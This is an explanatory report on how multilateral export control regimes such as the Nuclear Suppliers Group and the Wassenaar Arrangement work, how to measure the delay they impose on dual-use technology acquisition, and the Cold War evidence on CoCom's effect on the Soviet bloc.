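# The effectiveness of multilateral export controls in delaying the acquisition of dual-use technology

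## What are the multilateral export control regimes and how do they work?

Export controls are national laws that require exporters to get a government licence before sending certain goods, materials, software or technology abroad. Many controlled items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A machine tool that mills turbine blades for airliners can also mill parts for uranium enrichment centrifuges, and thiodiglycol is used to make both some inks and mustard gas. Since the early Cold War, groups of supplier states have tried to coordinate their licensing. These groups, called export control regimes, are informal and not based on a treaty. Their members agree on guidelines and lists of items to control, then apply them through their own laws.

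GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002), an audit for Congress by what is now the US Government Accountability Office, gives the regimes' collective aim as stopping worrying purchases where possible, and otherwise making them slower, riskier or more expensive. This aim is fairly modest, but a supplier acting alone can rarely achieve it. If a firm in another country offers a comparable machine and its government does not object (specialists call this foreign availability), the target state, whose acquisition the supplier wanted to prevent or delay, is held up by only a few weeks, and the refusing country loses the order. Suppliers therefore have commercial as well as strategic reasons to coordinate. Fifteen states began meeting in Vienna in 1971 to settle common rules for nuclear exports, and their own history, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*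 (2026), gives "fair commercial competition" as part of the objective.

Suppliers have set up six of these groups since 1949. The founding dates and triggers in the table come mostly from GAO. *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls* (Brockmann 2019), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, dates the oldest group, CoCom, from 1950 to 1994. The groups themselves reported the recent membership figures in the Briefing Book, in a Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) presentation to diplomats in New York, and in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The two counts from 2002 are probably somewhat low now.

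| Body | Years | Members | Items covered | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom (Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Strategic Export Controls) | 1949–1994 | Western states led by the US | Military and dual-use items bound for the Eastern bloc | The Cold War |
| Zangger Committee | 1971– | 39 (2026), with China and Russia | Nuclear material and purpose-built nuclear equipment | Undefined terms in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
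| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975– | 48 (2026), with China and Russia | Nuclear items, plus a separate dual-use list | India's nuclear explosion of 1974 |
| Australia Group | 1985– | 33 (2002) | Chemical precursors, pathogens, toxins and production equipment | Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987– | 33 (2002), with Russia | Missiles, drones, their parts and the means of making them | Missile programmes of the 1970s and early 1980s |
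| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996– | 42 (2025), with Russia, without China | Conventional arms, and dual-use items from lasers to chips | The end of CoCom |

CoCom targeted the Soviet Union and its allies. Each of its successors deals with a type of weapon, whichever country seeks it. The Zangger Committee covers only items made for nuclear use, so it has little bearing on dual-use trade.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime were all created in response to earlier weapons programmes or attacks, and their control lists have tended to grow the same way. The Nuclear Suppliers Group added its dual-use list only after the 1991 Gulf War and the revelations about Iraq's weapons programme. This limits what the controls can do, because late controls can slow only the purchases a programme still has to make.

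### One machine tool, from order to refusal

A South Korean manufacturer that receives an order for a precision machine tool from an engineering company in a country outside the regimes first checks the control list, which sets out the technical specifications of items that need a licence. Brockmann explains that these lists use parameters and thresholds so that licensing catches the transfers that matter without restricting ordinary trade. For a machine tool, the key parameter is accuracy, roughly how closely the moving parts return to the same position each time. For a rechargeable battery cell, it is energy density. The National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) gives the current European Union threshold as 500 watt-hours per kilogram, and cells below it are not on the list.

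Exporters generally work from a national list in which their government has combined the lists of all the regimes. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) prints a code letter under each entry that comes from an international agreement, such as N for the nuclear suppliers' dual-use list or W for Wassenaar. The nuclear suppliers' items include precision machine tools, which need a licence if they are accurate enough.

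The exporter must next establish who will use the item. Since September 2026, Korean exporters have had to verify the purchaser, the ultimate consignee, the end user and the intended use before applying for a licence, according to *Korea's Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026), a briefing by the Korean law firm Yulchon. If the deal changes after the licence is issued, the exporter must stop the shipment and consult the ministry. It must consult the ministry again if the buyer later asks for consent to resell. These duties are meant to prevent diversion, the movement of a lawfully exported item to a forbidden user or use. The rules let exporters choose how to check, so preventing diversion depends a good deal on how thoroughly a firm investigates when it could lose a sale.

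Korea's trade ministry then decides on the application without any regime body seeing it. Each member judges for itself which countries are a concern. Sometimes officials make no formal decision because they have already told the firm not to apply. GAO heard that Australia, France and Japan, among others, did this. It saves time, but an informal refusal leaves no record for other members to read.

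If the ministry formally refuses, it sends a denial notice to the other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Members share these notices because a refused buyer will try other suppliers, and the chair of one regime told GAO that a month's delay was more than enough time to find one. In 2002, the nuclear suppliers' electronic system delivered notices within two days on average, while the missile regime sent them monthly on paper.

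Suppose Korea refuses a sale and the buyer then approaches a German manufacturer. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's "no undercut" policy, Germany should consult Korea before approving a similar sale, but it may still approve the sale afterwards. The Australia Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime have the same policy. When GAO examined the Wassenaar Arrangement, a member could sell first and inform the others later. Korea's refusal therefore constrained other members more if the item was on the nuclear list than if it was only on the Wassenaar list.

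A buyer may also change the order and ask for a slightly less accurate machine, just under the threshold. The machine is then not on the control list, but it may still fall under a catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted items when the exporter knows, or hears from the government, that they are meant for a weapons programme. In June 2002 the Australia Group became the first regime to require its members to have a catch-all control, and the nuclear suppliers' dual-use guidelines now include a section on it too.

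Catch-all controls close a gap, but they depend on what the exporter knew. GAO found that some member governments had to prove an exporter's absolute knowledge of the weapons use, while the United States had to prove only that the exporter knew or suspected it. Two firms with the same suspicion about a buyer could therefore be in different legal positions. The US Commerce Department acknowledged that such cases were hard to detect and prosecute. Members also did not have to report catch-all refusals, so Germany might never have learned that Korea had refused to export the less accurate machine.

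### Promises without a treaty

Brockmann describes the regimes as only politically binding. Members of the Zangger Committee, for example, exchanged notes declaring that each would apply the agreed understandings through its own law, and the committee itself says those understandings have no status in international law. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, legally binds its parties, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to check on them. The regimes have no inspectors of their own. When a member seems to be breaking its commitments, the others can complain or share what their intelligence services have noticed.

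In January 2001, Russia shipped nuclear fuel to the Tarapur power reactors in India, although 32 of the 34 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had declared at a special meeting the month before that the shipment would be inconsistent with Russia's commitments. Members had agreed not to supply countries that, like India, kept some nuclear facilities outside international inspection. Russia relied on a safety exemption, and Tarapur itself was under inspection. Several governments sent protest notes and the US State Department publicly condemned the shipment, but the group had no further step it could take.

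Decisions require consensus, so a single objection can block a new list entry or procedure. GAO heard many complaints about Russia's objections, but American officials also said the rule suited them because it kept out proposals the United States opposed.

National discretion weakens the controls further. In January 2002 the United States announced that it would allow exports of computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS (an old measure of computing speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second) to countries such as China, India and Russia without individual licences. The Wassenaar threshold was then 28,000, and the regime raised it to match eight months later. Members have also not always had a working licensing system. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, describes rigorous national controls as an obligation of membership, but Argentina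 joined in 1996 and had no dual-use controls in force until June 2000.

The only binding layer is UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which since 2004 has required every state to have export controls adequate to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from spreading, especially to terrorists. Many states outside the regimes have since copied the regimes' control lists. Others regard the regimes as a suppliers' cartel, and developing countries have long argued that the regimes infringe their treaty right to peaceful nuclear technology. *Non-proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) traces that complaint through three UN General Assembly resolutions, adopted in 2021, 2022 and 2024 with growing support. China, itself a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, submitted all three.

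Unlike the export control regimes, sanctions name their targets. Wassenaar members have tried and failed more than once to agree on a list of countries of concern. The European Union, by contrast, used its own sanctions in late 2026 to tighten restrictions on 15 Russian organisations, as reported in The Brussels Times' *Russia's military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted* (2026). EU sanctions law also bans the sale to Russia of anything on the EU's dual-use export control list, with some exceptions, so adding an item to that list bans its sale to Russia the same day.

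States can also coordinate similar controls without going through a regime. South Korea, part of the coalition against Russia, requires case-by-case approval to export 1,402 items to Russia beyond those on its regular strategic list, according to The Korea Times' *Korea says no confirmed fuel exports to Russia* (2026). Its government says it considers international coordination when choosing these items. Such a coalition can act quickly and exclude states that would object, but it also leaves out any supplier that chooses not to join.

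### The audit of 2002 and what came of it

GAO found that members often failed to share information the regimes depend on, and that the United States was one of them. Between 1996 and 2002 it refused 27 licences to export items on the Australia Group's list to buyers in countries including China, India and Syria, and reported none of the refusals to the group. Fifteen involved chemicals that could serve as precursors for toxic agents. The State Department said it had refused the licences for reasons other than chemical and biological weapons. Officials at the group's secretariat said it should have reported the refusals regardless, and according to the department's own documents, reviewers had considered chemical or biological weapons concerns in at least 13 of the cases.

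Depending on the regime, between 45 and 65 percent of members had never reported refusing an export, and three countries accounted for 66 percent of the 951 denial notices on file. Some members may have had little to report, since a country that makes few sensitive goods will receive few export applications. Wassenaar, the only regime with deadlines, received about 36 percent of its notices on time. Its secretariat objected that this figure was premature because not all the notices were in its new database yet. When GAO asked the State Department for notices, the search took six months for the two regimes that still used paper and minutes for the two with electronic systems.

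Members were also slow to turn agreed list changes into law. The European Union adopted Wassenaar's December 2000 changes within three months, but the United States took 15 months to finish. In the meantime, a buyer could look for a supplier in a member country that had not yet adopted the changes.

These findings concern paperwork, and GAO did not show that a late or missing notice had let a particular shipment through. The State Department went further, saying that the report revealed no shortcomings that mattered for nonproliferation, and GAO cited Tarapur in response. Perhaps the most awkward finding was that neither the regimes nor any government GAO contacted had explicit criteria for judging whether the regimes worked, although several had declared the regimes effective.

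GAO recommended better reporting, a strategy for strengthening the regimes, and criteria for judging their success. The US government did little in response. For years, the State Department told GAO that the National Security Council was studying the matter. GAO eventually recorded that the council had never completed the study and that it expected no further action.

The regimes themselves have a more mixed record. Most Wassenaar members gained an electronic reporting system in January 2002, just after the period GAO measured, so punctuality may well have improved, but members keep their notices confidential, which makes this hard for outsiders to confirm. Governments are plainly still slow to adopt list changes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group still lets each government either apply changes when the group announces them each year or wait for the official publication, which comes every three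 years. In the European Union the lag has grown. Wassenaar members agreed in December 2025 to drop underwater vision and lighting systems from their list, but the EU did not remove its own entries until 20 November 2026, more than eleven months later. That change relaxed controls, so the delay hurt only exporters, but a tightening agreed at the same meeting would have waited just as long.

### The regimes in 2025 and 2026

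Russia and Ukraine were both still among the Wassenaar Arrangement's 42 participating states at its plenary in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025. Members agreed on a statement and made small changes to the control list entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also removed some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. South Korea took over the chair for 2026, and the next plenary, the thirtieth-anniversary meeting, is in Vienna in December 2026.

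The regimes still reach decisions, but they seem to do so most easily on uncontroversial subjects. Several of the regime decisions that reached the EU list in 2026 loosened controls. The general power threshold for one common class of industrial laser doubled from one kilowatt to two, and the battery threshold rose from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram. The clearest tightening came from the Australia Group, the only one of the four regimes that Russia has not joined. Its members lowered the threshold for automated machines that build DNA and RNA from chains of more than 1,500 bases to chains of more than 500. In 2002, one government told GAO that the group reached agreement more easily because Russia was absent. The new DNA and RNA threshold is consistent with that explanation, but a single entry cannot prove it.

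In a January 2024 white paper, the European Commission cited reports that Russia had blocked new controls on emerging technologies within Wassenaar. KBS World's *Thứ trưởng Thương mại Mỹ đề xuất thảo luận về hệ thống* reports that Alan Estevez, then the US under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, made a similar argument at a seminar in Washington. He said that Wassenaar was not keeping pace with technology and that the other members could not respond effectively because it runs by consensus and Russia is a member. He wanted a new arrangement built around the few countries that can make the relevant technology. Because the regimes deliberate in private, these accounts give only one side of the dispute.

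The European Union has worked around the impasse. Under EU law, the Commission can add items to the common dual-use list only if they reflect commitments that member states have accepted under the regimes or a treaty. In May 2025 the member states therefore accepted their own commitments as Wassenaar participants, outside its consensus decisions. The Commission adopted the resulting list on 8 September 2025 (Helder, 2025, *EU updates dual use export control list*). It contained a new "500 series" of EU-only entries that covered quantum computers and very powerful chips, among other things.

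The member states accepted further controls in April 2026, which took effect on 20 November. The 2025 entry had covered chips with a Total Processing Performance, a measure of peak computing power, of 6,000 or more. According to The National Law Review, the new entry lowers that threshold to 1,600 for data-centre chips with a performance density (processing performance per square millimetre) of at least 5.92. The new controls also cover several kinds of chipmaking equipment, including tools for inspecting and coating the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuit patterns.

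Other members are taking similar steps. Norway copies the EU list into its own regulations (Mondaq, *EU Updates Annex I To The Dual-use Regulation*, 2026) and will presumably adopt the new entries. South Korea added advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment to its list in September 2026. Yulchon attributes that update to decisions of the four regimes, whereas the EU treats its own chip controls as outside them, so even the legal basis for these lists varies between governments. The lists let governments impose controls without waiting for Russia's agreement. But a Wassenaar member that has not accepted the extra commitments can sell the same chips to any buyer without breaking a promise to the group.

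## What counts as delay, and how can it be measured?

Delay is the time between the date a target state would have had a capability without a control and the date it has that capability with the control. Only one of those dates ever occurs, so analysts have to estimate the other. Much of the disagreement about export controls is about that estimate.

Delay here refers to a capability, such as a working enrichment plant, rather than a shipment. If export controls make a machine tool arrive two years late at a plant whose buildings are three years behind schedule, they have delayed the machine but not the weapon. An expert panel faced this difficulty when assessing Cold War controls in the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* (1987). Soviet documents obtained by French intelligence showed that Soviet buyers met only about a third of their requirements for Western technology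 each year. They presumably waited for some of the rest, but nobody knew how much that wait had delayed advanced weapons.

### Denial, delay, cost and quality

A control can delay a capability, deny it altogether, raise its price, or leave the buyer with fewer or worse items than it wanted. The National Academies panel described CoCom's aim as denying technology to the Soviet Union or at least delaying it.

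Export controls can block one technology but only hinder the weapons programme as a whole. Pakistan gave up trying to produce plutonium when foreign help ended, according to *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme relied heavily on theft, smuggling and the black market. Suppliers had denied the country one method of making bomb material, but its weapons programme continued, presumably with more difficulty and at greater expense.

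A higher price amounts to denial for a buyer who will not pay it. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) presents a RAND model of controls on AI in which each actor weighs the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it. Raising the cost changes the decision only for actors who valued the capability at little more than its original cost. A 40 percent price rise would deter a state that values a machine at 20 percent more than its market price, but not one that values it at ten times that price. The programmes that worry suppliers most are probably closer to the second case.

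### Four routes to the same machine

A target state has four ways to get a controlled item:

- **Open purchase:** it obtains a licence, or orders a model just below the control list's threshold.
- **Smuggling:** it evades the licensing system, or diverts a lawful export to a forbidden user.
- **A supplier outside the control:** where there is foreign availability, it buys a comparable item from a country that does not restrict the sale.
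- **Home production:** it makes the item, or a substitute, itself.

Beck (2000) recounts in *Reforming the Multilateral Export Control Regimes* that Iraq used front companies and brokers who claimed to be buying for commercial purposes. Even a control that can be evaded makes such purchases harder than buying openly. OTA points out that the buyer has to find an unscrupulous seller, who may not have enough of the item. Spare parts and technical help may be unavailable, and the programme may have to use a costlier production method. If the authorities discover one illegal purchase, they may also learn about the programme behind it.

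*Foreign availability described*, from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, explains the demanding test that US regulations set for foreign availability. The item must be comparable in quality, and the target country must be able to get enough of it from a non-US source to make the American control ineffective. According to the definitions in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, officials should compare function, technological approach, performance, service life and ease of maintenance. For countries such as China and Russia, the quantity must meet their military needs, so a foreign workshop that could supply only ten machines to an army needing a hundred would not pass. Even when an item passes, the president can keep the control on national security grounds, but must then negotiate with the supplying governments to remove the alternative source.

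The American test also counts items made inside the target country. When measuring delay, it is better to count domestic production separately, because building an industry usually takes far longer than buying from abroad, and a control can prompt a state to build one.

The fastest route that delivers enough items of adequate quality determines when the state gets what it wants:

Delay = time by the fastest route with the control − time by the fastest route without it

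Closing one route to a technology adds no delay if another is just as quick. Blocking nine out of ten sellers can achieve almost no delay if the tenth has enough stock.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state wants 100 machines and can arrange 50 single-machine shipments a year. Without controls, it has them all in two years. Now suppose suppliers end open sales and customs officers stop 30 percent of smuggled shipments. The state then needs about 143 attempts on average (100 ÷ 0.7), which take about 2.9 years at 50 a year, a delay of roughly ten months. If it loses both the goods and the money whenever a shipment is stopped, it also pays for 143 machines to get 100, which raises the unit cost by about 43 percent.

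The state has some choice between getting fewer machines and spending more. If it has money for only 100 attempts, it gets about 70 machines after two years. If it can arrange 72 shipments a year, it gets all 100 on time and pays the extra 43 percent. In both cases, an observer who looked only at the date of the last delivery would conclude that the control had no effect.

Now add a home-production route that takes eight years from the start of the control.

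| Shipments stopped | Attempts needed | Rise in unit cost | Years by smuggling | Years by home production | Fastest route | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 143 | 43% | 2.9 | 8 | Smuggling | 0.9 |
| 50% | 200 | 100% | 4 | 8 | Smuggling | 2 |
| 75% | 400 | 300% | 8 | 8 | Either | 6 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 900% | 20 | 8 | Home production | 6 |

Until customs officers stop 75 percent of shipments, the delay depends on smuggling, and better enforcement lengthens it. The gains grow as enforcement improves. Raising the share of shipments stopped from 30 to 50 percent adds a little over a year, and raising it from 50 to 75 percent adds four years. Above 75 percent, the delay depends on home production and stays at six years even if officers stop every shipment. A supplier outside the control that could deliver all 100 machines within three years would cap the delay at one year, however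 good enforcement was.

In practice, a state can smuggle machines and build its own at the same time, and a few smuggled machines may help its engineers copy the design. A seizure may also lead investigators to the rest of the smuggling network, making later shipments more likely to fail.

The share of shipments stopped is also hard to infer from the price. The National Academies panel cited intelligence estimates that the Soviet Union paid at least twice the market price for dual-use technology it obtained illegally. In the example, a doubled price would mean that customs officers had stopped half of all shipments, but middlemen's fees could double the price without any seizures.

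### Fixed goals and races

The value of a delay depends on what the state is trying to achieve. A first nuclear bomb is a fixed goal, so a four-year delay postpones it by four years and then ends. The time gained may still be valuable. The US Office of Technology Assessment thought that refusals of foreign technology had probably helped slow the Argentine and Brazilian nuclear programmes until both countries were ready to join the nonproliferation regime.

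In military computing, a state's position depends on how far ahead its rivals are. If performance doubles every two years, a state that consistently trails by four years is always two doublings behind, with a quarter of its rivals' performance. To maintain that gap, suppliers must hold back each new generation of technology as effectively as the last. If the lag falls to two years, the state will have half its rivals' performance. The effect of a given lag also depends on the pace of improvement. If performance doubled every year, a four-year lag would leave the state with a sixteenth of its rivals' performance.

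Sometimes a state needs to reach only a fixed level of capability. If it needs just enough computing power to simulate a warhead, it will eventually have it, even if it is four years behind. Sytsma makes a similar point about dangerous AI capabilities. After a leading developer demonstrates one, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, so export controls give only limited time to prepare defences. RAND has also examined the opposite possibility, that an early lead in advanced AI reinforces itself and followers fall further behind. In that case, even a short delay could have permanent effects.

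### Why the no-control date is hard to establish

Delay has to be measured against where the target state would have been without controls, so a gap can narrow even when controls cause a real delay. An article in Lawfare instead compares the gap before and after American controls on AI chips, arguing that three years of tightening did not open a durable gap with China and that the gap in fact narrowed. Suppose a country was 18 months behind when controls began and is 9 months behind now. That same observed gap could mean that the controls delayed the country by 6 months, if it would otherwise be only 3 months behind, or that they caused no delay, if it would be 9 months behind anyway.

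Comparisons between countries can mislead because governments aim controls at the buyers they fear most, who are often the most determined. Target states may therefore acquire more weapons technology than other states even if the controls work.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, found a related bias in a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. He argues that since the late 1970s, American sanctions have failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way but have deterred states that depend on the United States from starting one. The states that went ahead had little to lose, so the recorded success rate of sanctions looks poor.

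Miller studied sanctions, which threaten much wider losses than being refused a machine tool, so his result does not apply directly to export controls. Some of his logic probably still holds, since a government that expects years of trouble buying parts may never start a program. OTA considered it logical to assume that controls had some deterrent effect, even if nobody could estimate it.

A long wait may also have little to do with suppliers. *Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe 2015) observes that states technically able to make material for nuclear weapons have tended to delay or forgo building the weapons. Sabotage or poor management can hold up a plant, and a government can lose interest when a threat recedes. Because weapons programmes are secret, outsiders often cannot tell which of these caused a delay. GAO found that many regime members had never reported a refusal, so the suppliers'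 own records are of limited help.

Several policies also changed at about the same time. In Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), a round table on Miller's later book *Stopping the Bomb*, Julia Macdonald notes that the Nuclear Suppliers Group emerged in the same period as the sanctions Miller credits, so their effects are hard to separate. Andrew Coe says the book neglects the Soviet Union, which he argues worked with the United States to prevent proliferation. A contributor to ISSF, a forum for security scholars, suggests other explanations for the fall in the number of states seeking nuclear weapons, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the spread of nuclear-weapon-free zones. Export controls may have contributed a lot to that fall or very little.

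### What different kinds of evidence can show

A good case history follows a purchase from the order to the refusal and the buyer's next step. It can show which route the buyer took, how many months it lost, and whether the missing part was what held up the programme. The historian still has to imagine how the programme would have gone without the control. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) could "easily imagine" South Africa building dozens of nuclear weapons instead of six, and thought that Iraq might have built some before it invaded Kuwait. Both suggestions are plausible, but OTA did not estimate the years lost and judged that the delay was probably impossible to quantify.

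Cross-country regressions compare many states over many years, so they can detect programmes that never began, which case histories easily miss. But according to Coe's review in Saunders and colleagues, only nine allied or non-aligned states pursued nuclear weapons after 1964, which is very few cases for separating the effects of treaties, sanctions and supplier controls. When a regime adds an item to its list, the change also affects most outsiders at once, which leaves few comparable states without the control. And a regression that estimates whether a state starts a programme does not measure how many years a control delayed the states that did.

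Trade data are better suited to measuring prices and quantities. If exports to a target state fall while exports of the same goods to its neighbour rise, smuggling is a likely explanation. But control lists and customs statistics classify goods differently. The National Academies panel found that the US Commerce Department had approved about $26.1 billion of exports in its computer category under individual licences, while the United States exported only $15 billion of computers in 1985. The figures differed mainly because the licensing category included many other products that contained a microprocessor.

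The panel noted that national security controls had been in place for so long that comparing trade before and after them was usually impossible. Such comparisons are easier for measures with a clear starting date, such as the 2022 controls on Russia. Even then, trade data cover only the goods that crossed a border, so they do not show what a weapons programme managed to do with them.

The US Defense Department tried to measure the benefits more directly in 1985. Its experts selected 79 militarily important cases from about 2,000 licence applications, mostly refused ones for exports to the Soviet bloc. They estimated that approval would have saved the Soviet Union between $6.6 billion and $13.3 billion over 13 years. The National Academies panel was unconvinced. The study had not checked whether the Soviet Union could get the technology elsewhere or make use of it, and it treated a refused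 licence as a successful denial. In effect, it covered only one of the four routes, open purchase. The panel asked for the supporting data but did not receive them.

### Costs to suppliers and the spur to home production

In 1958 the economist Thomas Schelling argued that export controls should weaken another country enough to justify the losses to the country imposing them, including any loss of military strength. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) quotes his definition and describes the objective as largely unchanged. By that standard, even controls that cause a long delay might not be justified.

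A study commissioned by the National Academies panel estimated that controls cost the US economy $9.3 billion in 1985, including $5.9 billion in lost sales to other Western countries and $1.4 billion in lost sales to the Eastern bloc. The study compared the existing system with one in which all CoCom members administered the same controls, so the figure mainly reflects the cost to the United States of having a different, often more burdensome system than its allies. Better coordination could in principle have avoided much of this cost. A later estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* ranged from $500 million to $14 billion, and the report described any effect on long-run growth as far more uncertain.

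When the supplier and the target state are competing to develop a technology, these costs also affect the supplier's lead. The 1985 estimate included $0.5 billion in reduced research and development. If a control delays the target state by two years but lost revenue slows the supplier's industry by six months, the lead grows by only eighteen months.

Domestic production can reduce the benefit further. In the example with 90 percent of shipments stopped, the state waits eight years for its machines instead of two. By then it has a machine-tool industry that it might never have built otherwise, and suppliers may be unable to delay its next order. If the control also leads the government to spend more on that industry and finish it in five years, the delay to the first order falls from six years to three.

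Suppliers may also overestimate how long home production takes. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports on a paper by R. Scott Kemp, who rejects the belief that most countries' ability to develop nuclear weapons depends on what they can buy abroad. If he is right, the upper limit on delay is lower than many policymakers assume. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021) finds that, among policies against nuclear programmes in general, some of the most prominent coercive ones carry the greatest risk of backfiring. A control that pushed a hesitant government into a serious weapons programme could lead it to acquire the weapon sooner, making the delay negative.

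## Did Western controls in the Cold War keep the Soviet bloc behind?

The Soviet Union was about five to ten years behind the West in most dual-use technology as the Cold War ended, according to American estimates. CoCom, the committee through which Western states coordinated their export controls, had tried for four decades to keep it behind. The controls did make Western technology slower and more expensive to obtain, but Soviet industry had enough other problems that it would probably have trailed anyway. National Academies panels with access to secret intelligence studied the controls in 1987 and 1991, but neither estimated how many years of the gap they had caused.

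### CoCom's lists and exceptions

By the 1970s, the main goal of American export controls was to keep rivals such as the Soviet Union at least one generation of technology behind, according to *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy* (Krige and Daniels, 2023).

CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, nuclear energy and dual-use items. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc had to ask the committee for a "general exception" to the embargo. Approval had to be unanimous, so any member could veto a sale. The United States used its veto most often, as Marks notes in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*. For the least sensitive dual-use items, known as "national discretion" items, governments could approve sales themselves.

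Unanimity caused few problems at first. Bown (2023) explains that the allies were still recovering from the war and relied on American aid, so the agreed lists mostly followed American interests. By the 1980s, Europe and Japan had first-rate manufacturers of their own, and the United States wanted a longer list than they did. It controlled 27 categories of dual-use items that were not on CoCom's list. Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* examines how the members achieved effective cooperation between 1949 and 1990. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a later article he co-wrote, puts more weight on the tensions among the allies and concludes that CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union.

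### The Soviet acquisition programme

In 1981, a KGB officer code-named Farewell supplied French intelligence with documents on how the Soviet Union planned, organised and paid for its collection of Western technology. The US Defense Department published figures from these documents in a 1985 white paper. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a chapter of the 1987 report, relies heavily on those figures.

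Soviet weapons designers submitted requests for Western hardware and documents, and the Military-Industrial Commission paid for them from a national fund of about half a billion rubles (roughly $735 million at the exchange rate the US government calculated for 1980). For example, the commission approved more than 200,000 rubles for selected research documents on American missile defence. Soviet intelligence services and their Eastern European partners filled most of the requests that were met.

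Between 1976 and 1980, the programme fully met more than 3,500 requests, about half of the total. The Soviets estimated that about 70 percent of the items they obtained in the West were subject to export controls. The aviation and armour ministries, which benefited most, credited the programme with saving $800 million of research, or more than 100,000 person-years of work. The panel warned that the officials who wrote these reports may have inflated their successes to impress their superiors.

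If the Soviet programme filled half of its requests over five years but only a third in any one year, it probably filled some of them a year or more late. The proportion of controlled items was about the same in 1981–1985, although Western controls had tightened by then. This could mean the tightening achieved little, but the total could have risen or fallen while the proportion stayed the same.

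Senior Western intelligence officials considered espionage the Soviet bloc's most valuable source of military technology, and export controls cannot stop spying. They ranked diversion of controlled goods second. Richard Mueller, a West German who had supplied the Soviet bloc since the early 1970s, reportedly had more than 75 firms at one point. In 1983, his front companies in South Africa and West Germany bought seven American VAX computers, which Soviet engineers could use to design chips. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the equipment, but some of it reached the Soviet Union.

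Soviet buyers could also buy technology legally in countries outside CoCom. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) reports that by 1990, diversion and legal purchases of this kind accounted for most successful acquisitions. Even before CoCom lifted its controls on most personal computers that year, the Soviet Union could buy such machines from Taiwan or South Korea if they contained no controlled American parts.

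From 1984, CoCom tried to persuade such countries to adopt their own controls, with limited success. The United States could threaten to withhold its technology from those that refused, but the National Academies panel called this threat hollow. In 1989, Taiwan had no formal export control system, yet the United States approved about $12.1 billion of licensed exports to it and refused less than $13 million.

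### What the 1987 panel found

Lew Allen, a former Air Force chief of staff, chaired the 1987 panel. Its members included a former defense secretary, a former deputy director of the CIA and technology executives. They heard classified briefings and visited eleven countries. Their consultants analysed 1,618 licence applications from Commerce Department files, and 170 companies answered a survey.

The panel agreed unanimously that multilateral controls were justified but that the American system covered far too much. About 40 percent of American exports of nonmilitary manufactured goods in 1985 required a licence. Ninety percent of individual licence applications were for sales to non-communist countries, and only about 13 percent concerned the most sensitive items, according to the National Academies. Roughly two-thirds were for goods that CoCom members could send to China without consulting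 the committee. This left officials less time for sensitive exports, and one American customs officer stationed abroad told the panel that officers spent most of their time chasing after PCs.

In one case, export controls delayed an American sale without denying the Soviet bloc the technology. An American company waited 910 days for permission to sell a $450,000 spectrometer, an instrument for chemical analysis, to a medical research institute in Eastern Europe. The spectrometer was not on the control list, but it contained processors and disk drives that firms in several countries made by the million. While the company waited, a German competitor sold several similar systems to the Soviet bloc.

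The National Academies panel was also able to make a rare comparison of trade before and after a change in controls. In April 1984, the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for about half the categories of analytic instruments that had needed one, and by the third quarter American exports were roughly 7 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. After the department reimposed many of the controls, exports fell to 12 percent below the expected level. The comparison measures the short-run effect of unilateral controls on American exports, but not whether Soviet buyers went without the instruments.

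The consultants who estimated the annual cost of the controls at $9.3 billion also calculated a loss of 188,000 jobs, about 7 percent of the manufacturing jobs that depended on exports. Including indirect effects, they put the loss of national output at about $17 billion. Newspapers led with the cost and job figures, but the panel treated the estimates as a first approximation. It did not base its recommendations on them, partly because the calculation did not include how well the controls worked.

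### The Pentagon's reply

Richard Perle, the assistant defense secretary whose office oversaw export controls, dismissed the report as comments by "a group of largely interested parties". According to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, he objected to the business representatives on the panel, who included officers of Hewlett-Packard and General Electric. The Defense Department had paid for part of the study, but Perle said the money came from a branch then led by an opponent of his policy.

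Perle's objection to the survey was reasonable. In it, 52 percent of companies said they had lost sales because of controls, but exporters had an interest in saying so and outsiders could not easily check their claims. The analysis of licence applications is less open to this objection because it used the government's own files. Perle also complained of unproven assertions, but his department had not given the panel the data behind its own estimate of the benefits.

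The Pentagon study also projected that the United States and its allies would have had to spend an extra $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion on defence over 13 years, or about $0.6 billion to $1.1 billion a year, if officials had approved the sales it examined. Comparing this with the $9.3 billion annual cost of controls is misleading, because the avoided spending relates to a small sample of applications and the cost covers the whole American system.

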